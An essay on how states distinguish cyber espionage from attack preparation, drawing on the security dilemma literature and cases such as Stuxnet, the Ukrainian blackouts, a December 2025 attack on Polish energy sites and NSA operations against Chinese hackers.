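# Telling espionage from attack preparation in network intrusions

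## Network intrusions, their purposes and the security dilemma

A network intrusion is an unauthorised entry into a computer network. Governments routinely break into one another's networks, mostly to read what is there, but sometimes to prepare an attack or to learn what the other side's hackers are planning. The target state often discovers an intrusion long before it learns the purpose. Scholars disagree about how dangerous this delay is, and their disagreement centres on the security dilemma, an older idea from the study of international relations.

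Suppose that military aircraft from two rival states collide. While ministers on both sides decide whether to back down, technicians at one defence ministry step up their checks and find an intruder's program on a server in the regional command network. The program has been there for eleven months, has an administrator's password and contacts a machine abroad every few days, but it has damaged nothing. The minister now needs to know what it is for. The intruder may be reading message traffic, planning to black out the network on the first day of a war, or looking for the plans of the ministry's own hackers out of fear of them. The collision and the command network come from Buchanan and Cunningham (2020), in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, a study of how a future crisis between the United States and China might escalate. They think such discoveries are more likely in a crisis because defenders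 look hardest then.

Governments have misjudged intrusions before. In 1998 three teenagers broke into the US military's logistics systems, and Pentagon officials at first blamed Iraqi operators, as Kello (2017) recounts in *The Security Dilemma of Cyberspace*. The officials were wrong about the intruders' identity rather than their purpose, but the two are hard to separate, because an Iraqi officer would presumably have wanted something quite different from what a teenager wanted.

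### How an intrusion proceeds

Most steps in an intrusion are the same whatever the intruders want. They begin with reconnaissance from outside, learning who works at the target ministry, which software the staff use and whose email addresses appear in conference proceedings. Then they need a way in, often a document carrying malicious code that an employee opens. The code exploits a flaw in the program that displays the document, giving the intruders control of one desk computer with the rights of an ordinary user. Those rights are rarely enough, so they look for passwords or further flaws that will give them an administrator's privileges, which they use to move from machine to machine towards the server they want. Along the way they leave implants, software that preserves their access and carries out their commands. The last step is to copy data out or cause an effect, such as wiping files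 or shutting down equipment.

The best-known version of this sequence comes from Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), three analysts at the American defence company Lockheed Martin. Their paper, *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, divides an intrusion into seven stages: reconnaissance, weaponisation (packing the malicious code into a deliverable file), delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and "actions on objectives". The same definitions cover attack and espionage, which differ only in the last stage. The usual objective there is to copy data, but some intruders aim to corrupt or disable systems, and others only want to use the machine to reach another one. A machine used only for that purpose looks much like one on which a spy or saboteur has not yet finished.

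Hutchins and colleagues were writing for defenders who wanted to stop intruders as early as possible, and an intruder's purpose hardly matters for that job. MITRE's *ATT&CK Matrix for Enterprise*, a later and more detailed catalogue of intruders' methods that many defenders use, also separates theft from attack at the end. It has separate entries for gaining privileges, stealing credentials and moving between machines, and finishes with exfiltration, which means taking data out, and impact. MITRE's *Impact* entry covers manipulating, interrupting or destroying systems and data. Intruders sometimes use these techniques to cover up a theft, so they don't always indicate an attack.

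It is hard to tell an intrusion's purpose from its early steps. Lin (2012), in *Escalation Dynamics and Conflict Termination in Cyberspace*, divides an operation into access, a vulnerability and a payload. If the target were a filing cabinet, these would be a path to the cabinet, a lock that is easy to pick and what the intruder does once the drawer is open. Spies and saboteurs take the same path and pick the same lock. In Lin's view, the payload is the only technical difference between them, and it can change. If the channel that carries stolen information out also carries instructions in, the intruder can remotely replace a spying payload with a destructive one. A ministry that correctly works out what an implant does today therefore can't be sure what it will do later.

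The word "only" is perhaps a little strong. A precise attack takes very detailed knowledge, and Lin's list includes the processor model, the exact build of the operating system and the hardware physically attached to the machine. A spy who wants email has no obvious use for some of that. But the list also includes which antivirus programs are running, and a spy who hopes to stay hidden needs to know that as much as an attacker does.

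### Espionage, attack and preparation

Cyber espionage is an intrusion to collect information without altering or damaging anything. A cyber attack disrupts, alters or destroys data, systems or what those systems control, such as a power station. Stealing data is not in itself an attack, however much is stolen, although newspapers use the word for both. Attack preparation lies between the two. The intruder gains access to a network and learns about it for a later attack, but may never launch one. A defensive intrusion is one a state makes to protect its own networks, for example by learning how an adversary's hackers work.

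American officers have also had trouble with this vocabulary. Their doctrine once had three terms, computer network attack, exploitation and defence, and "exploitation" covered both collecting intelligence and "enabling operations", which prepared for an attack. General James Cartwright, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, complained that "computer network attack" could mean anything from corrupting a database to destroying a power grid. He sent the services a new lexicon, *Joint Terminology for Cyberspace Operations*, which Richelson (2016), in *The United States and Cyberspace*, dates to 2010.

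Cartwright calls attack preparation "cyber operational preparation of the environment" and defines it as "non-intelligence enabling functions" in cyberspace, carried out "to plan and prepare for potential follow-on military operations". It includes identifying data, network configurations and connected physical structures to find a system's weaknesses. It also includes steps to assure future access to the system, or control of it, "during anticipated hostilities".

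Much of this describes what a spy does on entering a network. Only the word "non-intelligence" and the operation that may follow make it preparation, and both are facts about the intruder's plans. The ministry's technicians can recover a record of the scans, but not the plan behind them. The distinction is unclear even on the intruder's side. In the US military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, Carter, Feick and Undersander describe a commander gathering intelligence in order to prepare the environment. They warn that this becomes legally complicated in cyberspace, because the same capability serves to exploit and to attack, and its effects do not demonstrate intent.

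Cartwright accepted less ambiguity when the intruder was foreign. In his lexicon, hostile intent normally means the threat of an imminent hostile act. In cyberspace, American forces may also infer it from the technical attributes of the code they find, if that code could disrupt or destroy critical systems whenever an adversary chose. His examples are a logic bomb, which is destructive code that waits for a trigger, and "sleeper" malware. American planners would call such an implant contingency preparation if it were their own, but it could count as hostile intent if they found it in American systems. States judged one another's warships in much the same way long before computers.

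### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). It arises among groups that live side by side with no authority above them. Each must worry that the others will attack or dominate it, so each acquires power to be safe. That makes the others less safe, and they prepare for the worst, even if no group wants a war.

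Jervis (1978) argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that many of the means by which a state makes itself safer make other states less safe. Bars on a householder's windows alarm only burglars. But Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy that could do that could also raid Germany's coasts, cut off its trade and isolate its colonies. The ships would be just as much of a threat to Germany even if British leaders were sincere in saying they meant no harm.

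To explain why states that would all prefer peace may fail to get it, Jervis used Rousseau's story of the stag hunt. If all the hunters stay at their posts they catch the stag and eat well. A hunter who runs after a rabbit gets a small meal and costs the others theirs. Each hunter therefore ranks the outcomes in this order:

1. everyone stays;
2. I chase the rabbit while the others stay;
3. everyone chases rabbits;
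4. I stay while someone else runs.

In the stag hunt, all the hunters agree that catching the stag together is the best outcome, but a hunter who doubts the others does better to leave and chase a rabbit. States arm for the same reason. Jervis thought that fear of the worst outcome, cooperating while others defect, drives the security dilemma more than anything else. A state that would not be ruined by a surprise attack has time to wait and see, while a fragile one has to act on the first ambiguous sign.

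Critics can use this to challenge applying the idea to computer networks. If cyber attacks cannot destroy a state, a target can presumably risk waiting. Ben Buchanan applied the idea to networks in a book, and *The Cybersecurity Dilemma in a Nutshell*, a reader's outline of that book, reports his answer that a threat need not endanger a state's existence to merit a response. That is true, but it doesn't establish how strong the response would be.

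In Jervis's account, the severity of the security dilemma depends on two variables. The first is whether offence or defence has the advantage, meaning roughly whether it is easier to take what the other side has or to keep one's own. The second is whether an observer can tell offensive measures from defensive ones. Combining the two variables gives four cases.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
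|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive measures look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states acquire the same arms as aggressors, and striking first pays. | The dilemma is real but milder. New arms protect their owner more than they threaten others, so states can often find policies that suit both. |
| **Observers can tell them apart** | No security dilemma, but aggression may succeed. Peaceful states can arm differently from aggressors, whose choices give warning. | Doubly stable. Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive arms, and aggressors reveal themselves by buying them. |

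Jervis illustrates the second variable with nuclear weapons. Land-based missiles could destroy cities in retaliation or destroy the other side's missiles in a first strike, so a rival who counted them learned little about intentions. The submarine missiles of the 1970s were probably too inaccurate to hit many military targets and were not the main weapon against other submarines. If both sides needed only the ability to retaliate, each could build as many submarine missiles as it liked without frightening the other. An implant in a command network resembles the land-based missile because it can be used for either espionage or attack.

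Leaders' beliefs about the balance between offence and defence can matter more than the actual balance. Jervis placed Europe before 1914 close to the worst case because its leaders thought that offence had a large advantage and saw little difference between offensive and defensive postures. But he also argued that the technology of the day would have put them in the safest case if they had understood it.

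Which case computer networks belong to therefore depends partly on what officials think, and scholars also disagree about the facts. The common view is that offence has the advantage in cyberspace, but Rebecca Slayton of Cornell University disputes this in *Roundtable 10-6* (2018), in which Nye, Kollars and colleagues discuss Buchanan's book. She argues that some kinds of offence do well against some kinds of defence, so the balance has to be assessed for particular pairs of adversaries. If she is right, the security dilemma is milder for some pairs of states. Scholars disagree less about whether intrusions can be told apart. Buchanan and Cunningham report that most think leaders who found an intruder in a key network during a crisis could not rule out attack preparation. A ministry threatens nobody by repairing its own software, so these problems begin only when it enters someone else's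 network.

### Buchanan's argument

Buchanan made this argument in a 2017 book and condensed it in a short essay with the same main title, *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*. It has three premises. First, a state that wants the option of doing serious, targeted damage through a network must break in well in advance, even if it wants the option only as a deterrent or for a contingency. Second, a state that wants only to defend itself also has reason to break into foreign networks, because it can learn about coming threats there. Third, every intrusion into an important network threatens the state that suffers it, whatever the intruder's purpose, because the access could be enough to do harm. A target that cannot tell what the intruder intends may therefore mistake a contingency plan or a defensive intrusion for the start of an attack, and tension and perhaps escalation may follow even though neither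 state wishes the other harm.

Kello points out that the security dilemma in cyberspace is worse in one respect than the one Herz and Jervis described. Earlier rivals doubted each other's intentions but had fairly reliable information about each other's forces, and later they could watch troop movements by satellite. In cyberspace, rivals also lack good information about capabilities, and to get it they have to break into each other's networks.

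The weakest step in the argument is the last, that a frightened government will use force. Evidence about what state hackers do can support or undermine the premises about early access and defence, but this step depends on how leaders behave. Jon Lindsay of the University of Toronto, another contributor to the roundtable, doubts that a frightened government usually responds this way. If it did, the result would often be inadvertent escalation, which Lin defines as escalation through a deliberate act that the side taking it did not consider escalatory but the other side did.

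Buchanan had governments in mind, but a company could end up in the same position. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. If a lab's weights ended up on a foreign government's computers, the lab might try to trace the copy, confirm it was there or delete it, because otherwise the thief could keep using the model outside the lab's control.

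Buchanan notes that companies, unlike governments, may not legally hack back. A target could still find a company in its network and wonder who had sent it. In the roundtable, Nina Kollars objects that a theory built around states leaves out this uncertainty about how closely an intruder is tied to a government. She suggests that the uncertainty might restrain a target, which could not be sure that a state was to blame. Pentagon officials, however, at first saw a government behind the 1998 intrusion, though the teenagers responsible had no government backing.

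## Why attacks need early access and how spying provides it

Buchanan's first premise, that serious and targeted attacks need early access, matters because it means attackers usually have to break in during peacetime. If states could wait until war broke out, an intruder found in peacetime would nearly always be a spy, and the ministry that found an eleven-month-old implant in its command network would have much less to worry about.

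### What attackers can only do inside the target's network

Much of the work of developing a cyber operation takes place inside the adversary's network or depends on access to it. Buchanan and Cunningham, in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, contrast this with cruise missiles, tanks, bombers and even nuclear weapons, which take years to develop but which a country can design, build and test almost entirely at home. An intruder's access and malicious code also often work on only one network, whereas an army can point a missile at another target if plans change.

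Attackers who want to black out a city need to know which of the power company's computers sends commands to the substations and which command opens a circuit breaker. They also need some idea of how the engineers on duty will respond, because the blackout will be short if the engineers can simply close the breakers again. Companies build their networks differently, so an outsider can't get all this from a manual. In Buchanan and Cunningham's account, preparation largely determines how strong an attack's effects are and how long the attacker can sustain them. It also determines whether the attacker can avoid damaging systems it meant to spare.

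Stuxnet, the program that interfered with centrifuges at Iran's nuclear enrichment facilities, is the most famous example. The security company Kaspersky found evidence that espionage code preceded the attack code. Intruders spent months and perhaps years collecting information from Iranian targets, which Stuxnet's developers used to make the centrifuges misbehave in very specific ways. The program was so closely tailored to Iran that nobody could have used it against North Korean centrifuges. In the roundtable by Nye and colleagues, Rebecca Slayton describes the operation as an American and Israeli alternative to the bombing that some Israelis wanted. Bombing would have required knowing where the centrifuges were, but little knowledge of how their controllers worked.

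Attackers also prepared at length for the Ukrainian blackouts of December 2015 and December 2016. When Buchanan and Cunningham wrote in 2020, these were the only publicly known cyber attacks that had cut off power to hundreds of thousands of people. According to a review they quote, the greatest strength of the 2015 attackers was their long-term reconnaissance, more than their tools or expertise, which let them hit several sites in a synchronised sequence. For the second blackout, the attackers wrote code specifically for Ukraine's industrial control systems, the computers that run physical equipment. The code automated more of the attack and made it easier to repeat at scale.

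Iranian hackers similarly spent months inside the oil company Saudi Aramco and the casino company Sands before attacking them, and North Korean hackers did the same at Sony Pictures. These cases don't prove that the attackers needed months, since an intruder without a deadline may go slowly just to avoid attention.

### Attacks from outside

Some attacks need no access. In a denial-of-service attack, the attacker uses many machines to send traffic to a website until it can no longer respond to genuine visitors. The attacker needs little more than the site's address. Iranian hackers did this to American banks in 2012, and Buchanan and Cunningham judge that the attacks had little force. Once the traffic stops, the site can come back with its data and equipment intact.

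Denial-of-service attacks can have large effects. Nina Kollars, another contributor to the roundtable, points to the Mirai attack of October 2016, then the largest on record. Its author took over tens of thousands of household devices, such as digital cameras and DVD players, and directed their traffic at Dyn, a company that helps route internet traffic. This disrupted service at thousands of companies in Europe and the United States that depended on Dyn. The security journalist Brian Krebs traced the attack code to a turf war over customers who played the computer game Minecraft. A government could disrupt services this way, but it could not use a flood of traffic to make a centrifuge spin at the wrong speed.

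NotPetya, a 2017 Russian operation that reportedly did more than $10 billion in damage, is harder to classify. Buchanan and Cunningham count it among the attacks that took preparation. But according to the Slovak security company ESET, the attackers got in through M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, so they could prepare at a supplier and reach its customers through the software. Most of the companies that lost data would presumably have found no intruder in their own networks if they had looked a month earlier.

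An attack therefore requires early access to the target itself when it has to produce a chosen effect on a chosen system. A government that would settle for widespread, uncontrolled damage can do some of its preparation elsewhere. Buchanan's premise still holds because he limited it to targeted damage, but a ministry that finds no intruders in its network can't conclude that it is safe.

### From spying to attack

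Conversion means using access gained for spying to carry out or prepare an attack. How much extra work it takes depends on the attack. An intruder who reads a company's email with an administrator's password may be able to wipe its servers with the same password the same day. To cause a blackout, the intruder would probably have to find a way into the control network and learn how it works. That requires further, more specialised spying, and Buchanan and Cunningham note that the target may be unable to detect the shift from general to specific intelligence.

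They report some evidence that the 2015 operation in Ukraine began as espionage and only later became an attack. The evidence is suggestive at best. Investigators can see what the intruders collected during months of reconnaissance, but someone planning a blackout from the start would have collected much of the same information.

The history of the group behind the blackouts makes it easier to believe that an intrusion could turn from spying to attack. ESET attributes both blackouts to Sandworm, a group commonly identified with Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russian military intelligence. Sandworm has also broken into Polish companies, including energy companies, for about a decade. ESET classes most of those operations as covert espionage, for which the group used two malware families, BlackEnergy and GreyEnergy. Poland's investigators also associate the name BlackEnergy with Sandworm's destructive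 work against Ukrainian energy companies. An engineer who found BlackEnergy on a Polish company's server would have been right to call it a spying tool, but could not have ruled out a later attack.

Intruders can also pass their access to another group, which lets them enable sabotage without carrying it out themselves. In 2025, ESET observed UAC-0099 breaking into Ukrainian targets and passing selected ones to Sandworm for further operations. So even a target that correctly identifies an intruder as a spying unit with no history of destruction does not know who will have the access later.

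Buchanan and Cunningham found that American officials, in their policy on offensive operations, recognise the danger that a target will mistake espionage for attack preparation. Chinese writers recognise that attacks and preparation are hard to tell apart, but Buchanan and Cunningham found nothing in these writings about how this could escalate a crisis.

### The attack on Polish energy sites

A more recent case is publicly documented in much more detail. On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, intruders attacked Polish wind farms, solar farms and two plants that produce both heat and electricity. CERT Polska, one of the country's national computer incident response teams, investigated. Its *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) calls this the first cyber attack on Poland's energy sector with a purely destructive aim.

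| Target | Earliest trace that investigators dated | What the intruders did | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 30 wind and solar farms | 8 December 2025 | Disabled remote controllers and communication devices, and wiped some operators' computers | Grid operators lost contact with the sites, but the sites went on generating electricity |
| Large heat and power plant, serving nearly half a million customers | March 2025 | Ran data-wiping software and overwrote parts of some server disks | Security software stopped the wiping on more than 100 machines |
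| Smaller heat and power plant, serving about 50,000 residents | 18 December 2025 | Stopped industrial controllers and locked them with a password | A steam turbine and a water treatment system shut down for a short time, but customers kept their heat |

The intrusion at the large plant is the best evidence for conversion. According to CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*, published in January 2026, intruders first appeared there between March and May 2025. They reached a domain controller, the server that manages user accounts for a whole Windows network. From there they took screenshots of other machines and looked through files, mostly on computers with "scada" in their names, an abbreviation for software that supervises industrial equipment. In July they copied the entire database of user accounts and password data, after which they seem to have been inactive.

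Intruders were active in the plant's network again late in the year and stole more credentials. Someone also used stolen logins to search the cloud accounts of affected organisations for emails and files about industrial control systems and the modernisation of the networks they run on. On 29 December the intruders placed a wiper, a program that destroys data, on a domain controller and tried to run it across the plant through the network's own system for distributing settings. Security software blocked it, and they failed again with an altered version the same day.

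CERT Polska could not confirm that the spring and winter intruders were the same people. It leans that way because the first group had shown such interest in industrial systems and had apparently done nothing with the passwords it stole. If that is right, the network's owner suffered nine months of what looked like spying and then an attack. But people who meant to sabotage the plant from the beginning would also have been interested in its control systems. The case shows that the same access served for theft and then destruction. Nobody outside the intruders' organisation knows when they decided to destroy.

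The attack on the smaller plant complicates the claim that attacks take months. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces the intrusion to a wind farm, where the intruders broke into the firewall and then into a router that communicated over a private mobile network belonging to the regional grid operator. That network allowed any connected device to contact any other. The intruders began scanning it on 18 December and found a controller at the heat and power plant that still had its factory password. They explored the plant's network for about a week, connected to three industrial controllers on Christmas Day, and stopped those controllers on 29 December, 11 days after the scanning began.

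So eleven days were enough to shut down a turbine, while months of access at the large plant produced very little damage. Luck and defences explain part of the difference, since security software happened to catch the wiper, but the equipment explains more. At the wind and solar farms, the intruders logged in to many devices with default passwords and damaged them one after another, apparently with some automation. They also loaded corrupted software onto controllers. None of the affected sites used that version of the software, so CERT Polska infers that the intruders had probably obtained the original elsewhere. Where many sites use the same products and the default passwords are unchanged, attackers can do part of their preparation before they break in.

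The quick operation had limits. At the smaller plant, the intruders tried to reach several motor drives but contacted the wrong port, which CERT Polska attributes to incomplete reconnaissance. The operators quickly restarted the turbine. At the wind and solar farms, the intruders only cut communications, although CERT Polska thought they had enough access to risk interrupting generation. Even losing all 30 sites would not have destabilised the Polish grid. The effects were far smaller than those of the Ukrainian blackouts. The Polish case suggests that attackers can do crude damage to poorly protected equipment after a week or two, and it gives no reason to think they could do much better in that time.

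### Disagreement over the attackers

Investigators disagree about who carried out the attack, so it is unclear whether a spying group had turned to sabotage. CERT Polska found that the servers and routers the attackers used largely overlapped with infrastructure used by a group that Cisco calls Static Tundra and other companies call Berserk Bear, Ghost Blizzard or Dragonfly. According to public accounts, the group had a strong interest in the energy sector and could attack industrial devices, but nobody had publicly linked it to a destructive operation before.

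In its July 2026 statement *Cyber / Russia*, the European Union blamed the 16th Centre of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, for sabotaging Polish heat and power plants. It also blamed the centre for spying on French government bodies since 2010 and on the French defence industry in 2025. The magazine Holyrood, reporting on British sanctions announced at the time, lists Static Tundra and Berserk Bear among the centre's other names. However, the European Union also says that the centre controls several hacking groups, so the people who spied in France may not be the people who broke into the Polish plants.

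The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* makes the same attribution and adds that the failed attack could have left 500,000 people without electricity. That is hard to reconcile with CERT Polska's findings, which give nearly half a million as the number of customers who get heat from the large plant. CERT Polska also did not expect the loss of the wind and solar farms to destabilise the grid.

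ESET instead attributes the wiper to Sandworm, with medium confidence. It found that the wiper resembled one Sandworm had used in Ukraine, because both skipped certain folders and treated large files differently from small ones. The attackers had also distributed it in Sandworm's usual way, and ESET knew of no other group that had recently used wipers against targets in the European Union. However, ESET notes that Sandworm had usually hidden its work in Poland, either by only spying or by disguising destruction as an extortion attempt. *ELECTRUM*, by the American industrial security company Dragos, attributes the attack with moderate confidence to the group responsible for the 2015 and 2016 blackouts, which points to the same people. CERT Polska also saw the similarities but thought them too general to establish whether Sandworm had taken part.

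Both attributions could be partly right. ESET could not see how the intruders first got in, and it suggests that another group may have done the early work and passed on the access. But CERT Polska found that infrastructure associated with Static Tundra was used until the end of the operation, including for the connections that launched the wiper and damaged server disks. A complete handover therefore looks unlikely, though two groups could have shared the infrastructure or worked together.

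CERT Polska and the governments attribute the destructive attack to a group with no public record of destruction. If they are right, a target that relied on the group's past would have misjudged it. ESET and Dragos attribute the attack to a group already known for both spying and sabotage, which would mean it did both again. Using spying access for an attack looks more surprising in the first case, but the network's owner would have had little reason to feel safe in either.

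### Access can be lost

An intruder who has prepared an attack still has to keep access until it is needed. In the roundtable, Slayton objects that Buchanan makes this sound too easy by suggesting that intruders can stay in contact with their malicious software and launch the attack whenever they like. She gives three reasons why waiting is risky. Access is especially hard to keep in systems with no connection to the internet. The chance of discovery grows with time. The target may also unknowingly make the intruder's method useless at any moment by changing its systems, perhaps just by installing a routine update.

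Her objection means that peacetime preparation takes continuing work. An implant may lose its access or be discovered before it is needed, so a state that wants a dependable option has to keep checking its access, repair it when something changes and probably maintain a second way in. This requires more intrusions, and each return visit gives the target another chance to notice. Access does not always decay quickly, however. In the Polish case, intruders could still get in nine months after the first traces at the large plant, through accounts that required only a password.

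Slayton's objection also implies that an intruder who has prepared an attack has a reason to strike early in a crisis. Defenders search hardest then, so the intruder is most likely to lose access just when it may be wanted. Slayton offered the point as a correction to Buchanan's comparison, which treated cyber operations as having less momentum towards their final stage than conventional ones. But it makes his cybersecurity dilemma worse, because a frightened target has grounds to think that the intruder is in a hurry.

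Jon Lindsay, also in the roundtable, gives a reason for restraint. A failed attack exposes the intruder's methods, which it can then no longer use to collect information. A discovered spy also loses sources and methods, but can rebuild them with some effort and has not necessarily shown hostile intent. A state with a good source inside a foreign ministry will therefore often prefer to keep listening. Lindsay's reason for restraint weakens once the intruder expects to lose the source within days, because it then has much less to protect. This is also when Slayton's reason for haste becomes stronger.

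### Whether AI shortens the preparation

AI may do much of the slow work of an intrusion faster than people can, and it seems to have played a small part in the Polish attack already. The intruders also hit a manufacturing company that day, apparently because it was an easy target, and used a different wiper there. CERT Polska thinks a large language model probably wrote part of that wiper. The code contained nonsensical comments. It overwrote only parts of each file, presumably to save time, but in a way that took longer than overwriting the whole file.

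More capable AI could save attackers much more work than this. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists the time attacks take among nine reasons to think defenders have an advantage. If AI reduces that time, defenders lose some of the advantage. The money saved would be hard to calculate because earlier estimates of the cost of offensive operations differ by a factor of a million. Lohn describes 44 ways AI could affect cyber conflict, some of them helpful to defenders. He calls his assessments preliminary and does not conclude that AI will favour attackers overall.

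AI will probably shorten some parts of the preparation more than others. A model can search for flaws, move between machines and write malicious code at any hour and in many networks at once. It can also read a stolen wiring diagram in seconds, but for a tailored attack, the attackers must first steal that diagram, often from the target's own computers. If they want a precise physical effect, they may also need to test their code on similar equipment. Such attacks would still require early access, though it might be needed only days ahead instead of months.

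States would then have less reason to keep implants waiting in foreign infrastructure for years, as American officials accuse the Chinese group Volt Typhoon of doing. Some would probably do it anyway, because a government that waits for a crisis has to break in when defenders are most alert. They would all keep spying, since the information is valuable whether or not war comes.

Faster attack preparation could make ordinary espionage more threatening to the target. Today an expert might tell a minister that the implant in a command network has collected only message traffic, and that its owners would need several more weeks inside to prepare a serious attack. If AI can do those weeks of work overnight, that advice is no longer reassuring, even though neither the implant nor its owners' intentions have changed.

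Defenders can also use AI to look for intruders and to repair flaws sooner. If they could find most implants within days, Slayton's point about decay would apply much more strongly. Long waits between breaking in and attacking would become impractical, and a state that wanted to keep the option of attacking would have to break in repeatedly.

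## Why states enter foreign networks to defend their own

Buchanan's second premise is that a government with no wish to attack anyone still has reason to break into foreign networks. The premise makes the problem a security dilemma, because without it no state would break in out of fear of what the target's own hackers had been doing.

### What a defender can learn abroad

Defenders who stay in their own network see an adversary's work only when it reaches them, after the adversary has picked its targets and written its code. Of the seven stages of an intrusion that Hutchins and colleagues described, weaponisation takes place on the intruders' own machines, and reconnaissance often leaves little trace on the target's. Defenders have to operate outside their own network to observe either stage.

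Buchanan lists several things a state can learn in an adversary's network. The table adds the hackers' identity to that list and compares each item with what defenders could learn in their own networks.

| What a defensive intrusion can reveal | What defenders can do with it | What they could learn at home |
|---|---|---|
| Planned targets and likely methods of entry | Strengthen those systems first | Usually nothing before the first attempt |
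| Malicious code still in development | Write signatures, the patterns by which security software recognises code | The same, once someone has caught a copy |
| The servers that control the adversary's implants | Block traffic to and from them | Only servers that have already contacted their network |
| A software flaw that its maker does not know about | Warn the maker or protect their own systems | The flaw, if they find it themselves or catch an attack that uses it |
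| Who the hackers are and whom they work for | Judge what they want and decide how to respond | Inferences from their tools, habits and infrastructure |

In most of the cases listed here, the intrusion gives defenders more time. A security team can write a signature for malicious code once it has caught a copy, but by then the code has already been used against someone. Defenders can also use what the intrusion reveals to search their own systems for intruders who are already there. Michael Daniel, cybersecurity coordinator at the US National Security Council, said that hacking capabilities are "very easy to defend against" for anyone who knows much about them, which is why governments guard them so closely.

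The US National Security Agency (NSA) used such knowledge to protect US government networks through a program called TUTELAGE. According to *NSA Summaries*, Parsons's guide to documents leaked by Edward Snowden, analysts studied adversaries' methods from intelligence collected abroad, then loaded signatures and countermeasures onto sensors at the boundary between those networks and the internet. The system could block an incoming attempt, slow it down, send stolen data to an NSA server instead, or let the intruders believe they had succeeded. By 2011 it was working against 28 categories of threat. It stopped Chinese hackers' malicious emails to four senior officers, including the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

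In this case, the NSA needed foreign access only for information and did the blocking on American equipment. Presidential Policy Directive 20, which Barack Obama signed in secret in 2012, also provided for defensive operations that cause effects in an adversary's computers. Buchanan and Cunningham's *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* gives the example of interfering with an adversary's internet connection while the adversary is conducting an operation. The purpose is defensive, but disrupting someone else's system is still a cyber attack, and the target would very likely see it as one.

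Troops stationed inside a rival's border would give good warning of an invasion, but sending them there would itself be an invasion, as Buchanan points out. Governments tolerate a good deal of spying, so a defensive network intrusion is more likely to pass without a crisis, unless the target fears that an attack will follow.

### Moonlight Maze

In 1998 and 1999, in a case known as Moonlight Maze, Russian intruders collected information from many unclassified American networks. The US government responded by hacking into Russian computers to learn more. Buchanan and Cunningham give this purpose but don't say which computers the Americans entered or what they found. The case is therefore good evidence that a government will hack into foreign computers to investigate an intrusion, but it doesn't show whether doing so is useful.

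Washington's reaction to the Russian intrusion suggests how the American intrusion might have looked to Moscow. Richard Clarke, a senior White House security official, called the Russian activity "cyberwar reconnaissance". John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, told Congress that the country was "in the middle of a cyber war". Yet the Russians had only collected intelligence, as Buchanan stresses in the Defense One interview *Writing the Rules of Cyberwar*.

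A Russian official who applied Clarke's standard to the American intruders would have called their work reconnaissance for war too. The Russian government knew what its own hackers had been doing, so it could guess that the Americans had come to investigate. But the people who found the intrusion would have needed to know about the hacking as well, and intelligence services don't usually tell network administrators about their operations.

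### BYZANTINE CANDOR

Much more is public about an NSA operation against Chinese military hackers because of the Snowden documents. The NSA used the codename BYZANTINE HADES for Chinese intrusions in general and BYZANTINE CANDOR for one group. According to the Washington Free Beacon, this group concentrated on the US Defense Department, commercial oil deals and current geopolitical events. Parsons reports that the group stole more than 2,500 files from two defence contractors.

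The NSA's defenders asked Tailored Access Operations, the agency's hacking unit, for intelligence they could act on. According to Buchanan, the unit first broke into the intermediate machines the Chinese operators worked through and watched them from there. It then traced the operators back and broke into five computers from which they launched their intrusions. In late October 2009, according to the Washington Free Beacon, the NSA entered a virtual machine (a simulated computer running on a real one) linked to China's counterpart to the NSA, the Third Department of the Chinese military's General Staff.

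The unit learned whom the group planned to target next, including senior White House officials and employees of defence contractors. It also obtained the source code of the group's tools and details of the flaws it was exploiting. Parsons adds that the NSA found data from the group's victims and enough personal information to profile the probable team leader. The discovery of the victims' data makes the case a close precedent for tracing stolen files to the thief's systems, although neither Buchanan nor Parsons describes any attempt to delete the data.

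A Chinese officer who discovered the operation in 2009 would have seen someone reading the team leader's files and copying the unit's source code. That would have fit equally well with an effort to protect American networks, a plan to disable China's hackers at the start of a war, or an attempt to steal their tools. The NSA did reuse other countries' tools. Parsons describes documents on repurposing captured implants and taking over computers that foreign hackers had already broken into.

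Knowing the NSA's broader plans would have made the officer even more suspicious. *The Digital Arms Race*, an article by Appelbaum, Gibson and colleagues in the German magazine *Der Spiegel*, quotes NSA documents that treat surveillance as "Phase 0" of a strategy for network warfare. Access gained in that phase would later let the United States "control/destroy critical systems & networks at will". The officer would therefore have had good grounds to see the intrusion as preparation for an attack, even though the NSA's network defenders had asked for the operation.

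Access gained for defense can later be used for espionage. Techdirt's *Snowden Documents Show NSA Can't Keep Its Eyes On Its Own Papers* quotes *Der Spiegel*'s account of an NSA department that traced an attack to China and gained access to data that Chinese hackers had stolen from the United Nations. NSA staff then kept reading as the hackers collected more. A Chinese investigator who concluded at the outset that the Americans were tracing an attack would have been right, but that conclusion would soon have been out of date.

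Chinese officials could have learned of the intrusion into BYZANTINE CANDOR from the press, if they had not already found it themselves. *Der Spiegel* released the documents on 17 January 2015, according to EFF (2015), an American digital rights group. Two days later a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman dismissed "groundless accusations" that China had stolen secrets of the F-35 fighter, and no public crisis followed. This is only weak evidence that such intrusions are safe, because the entry was more than five years old by then and nobody in Beijing had to judge within hours what the intruder would do next.

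### The Dutch entry into Cozy Bear

In January 2018 the newspaper *de Volkskrant* and the television programme *Nieuwsuur* reported that hackers working for the Dutch intelligence service AIVD had entered the network of Cozy Bear in the summer of 2014. Western governments link this group to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group was working from a university building near Red Square in Moscow, and the Dutch also got into a security camera there. They could see who came in and compare the faces with those of known Russian spies.

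That November they watched the group attack the US State Department and passed on what they saw, which helped the Americans force the intruders out. They also saw Cozy Bear break into the Democratic National Committee, but a warning from inside an adversary's network helps only if defenders act on it in time, and the theft of the party's emails went ahead.

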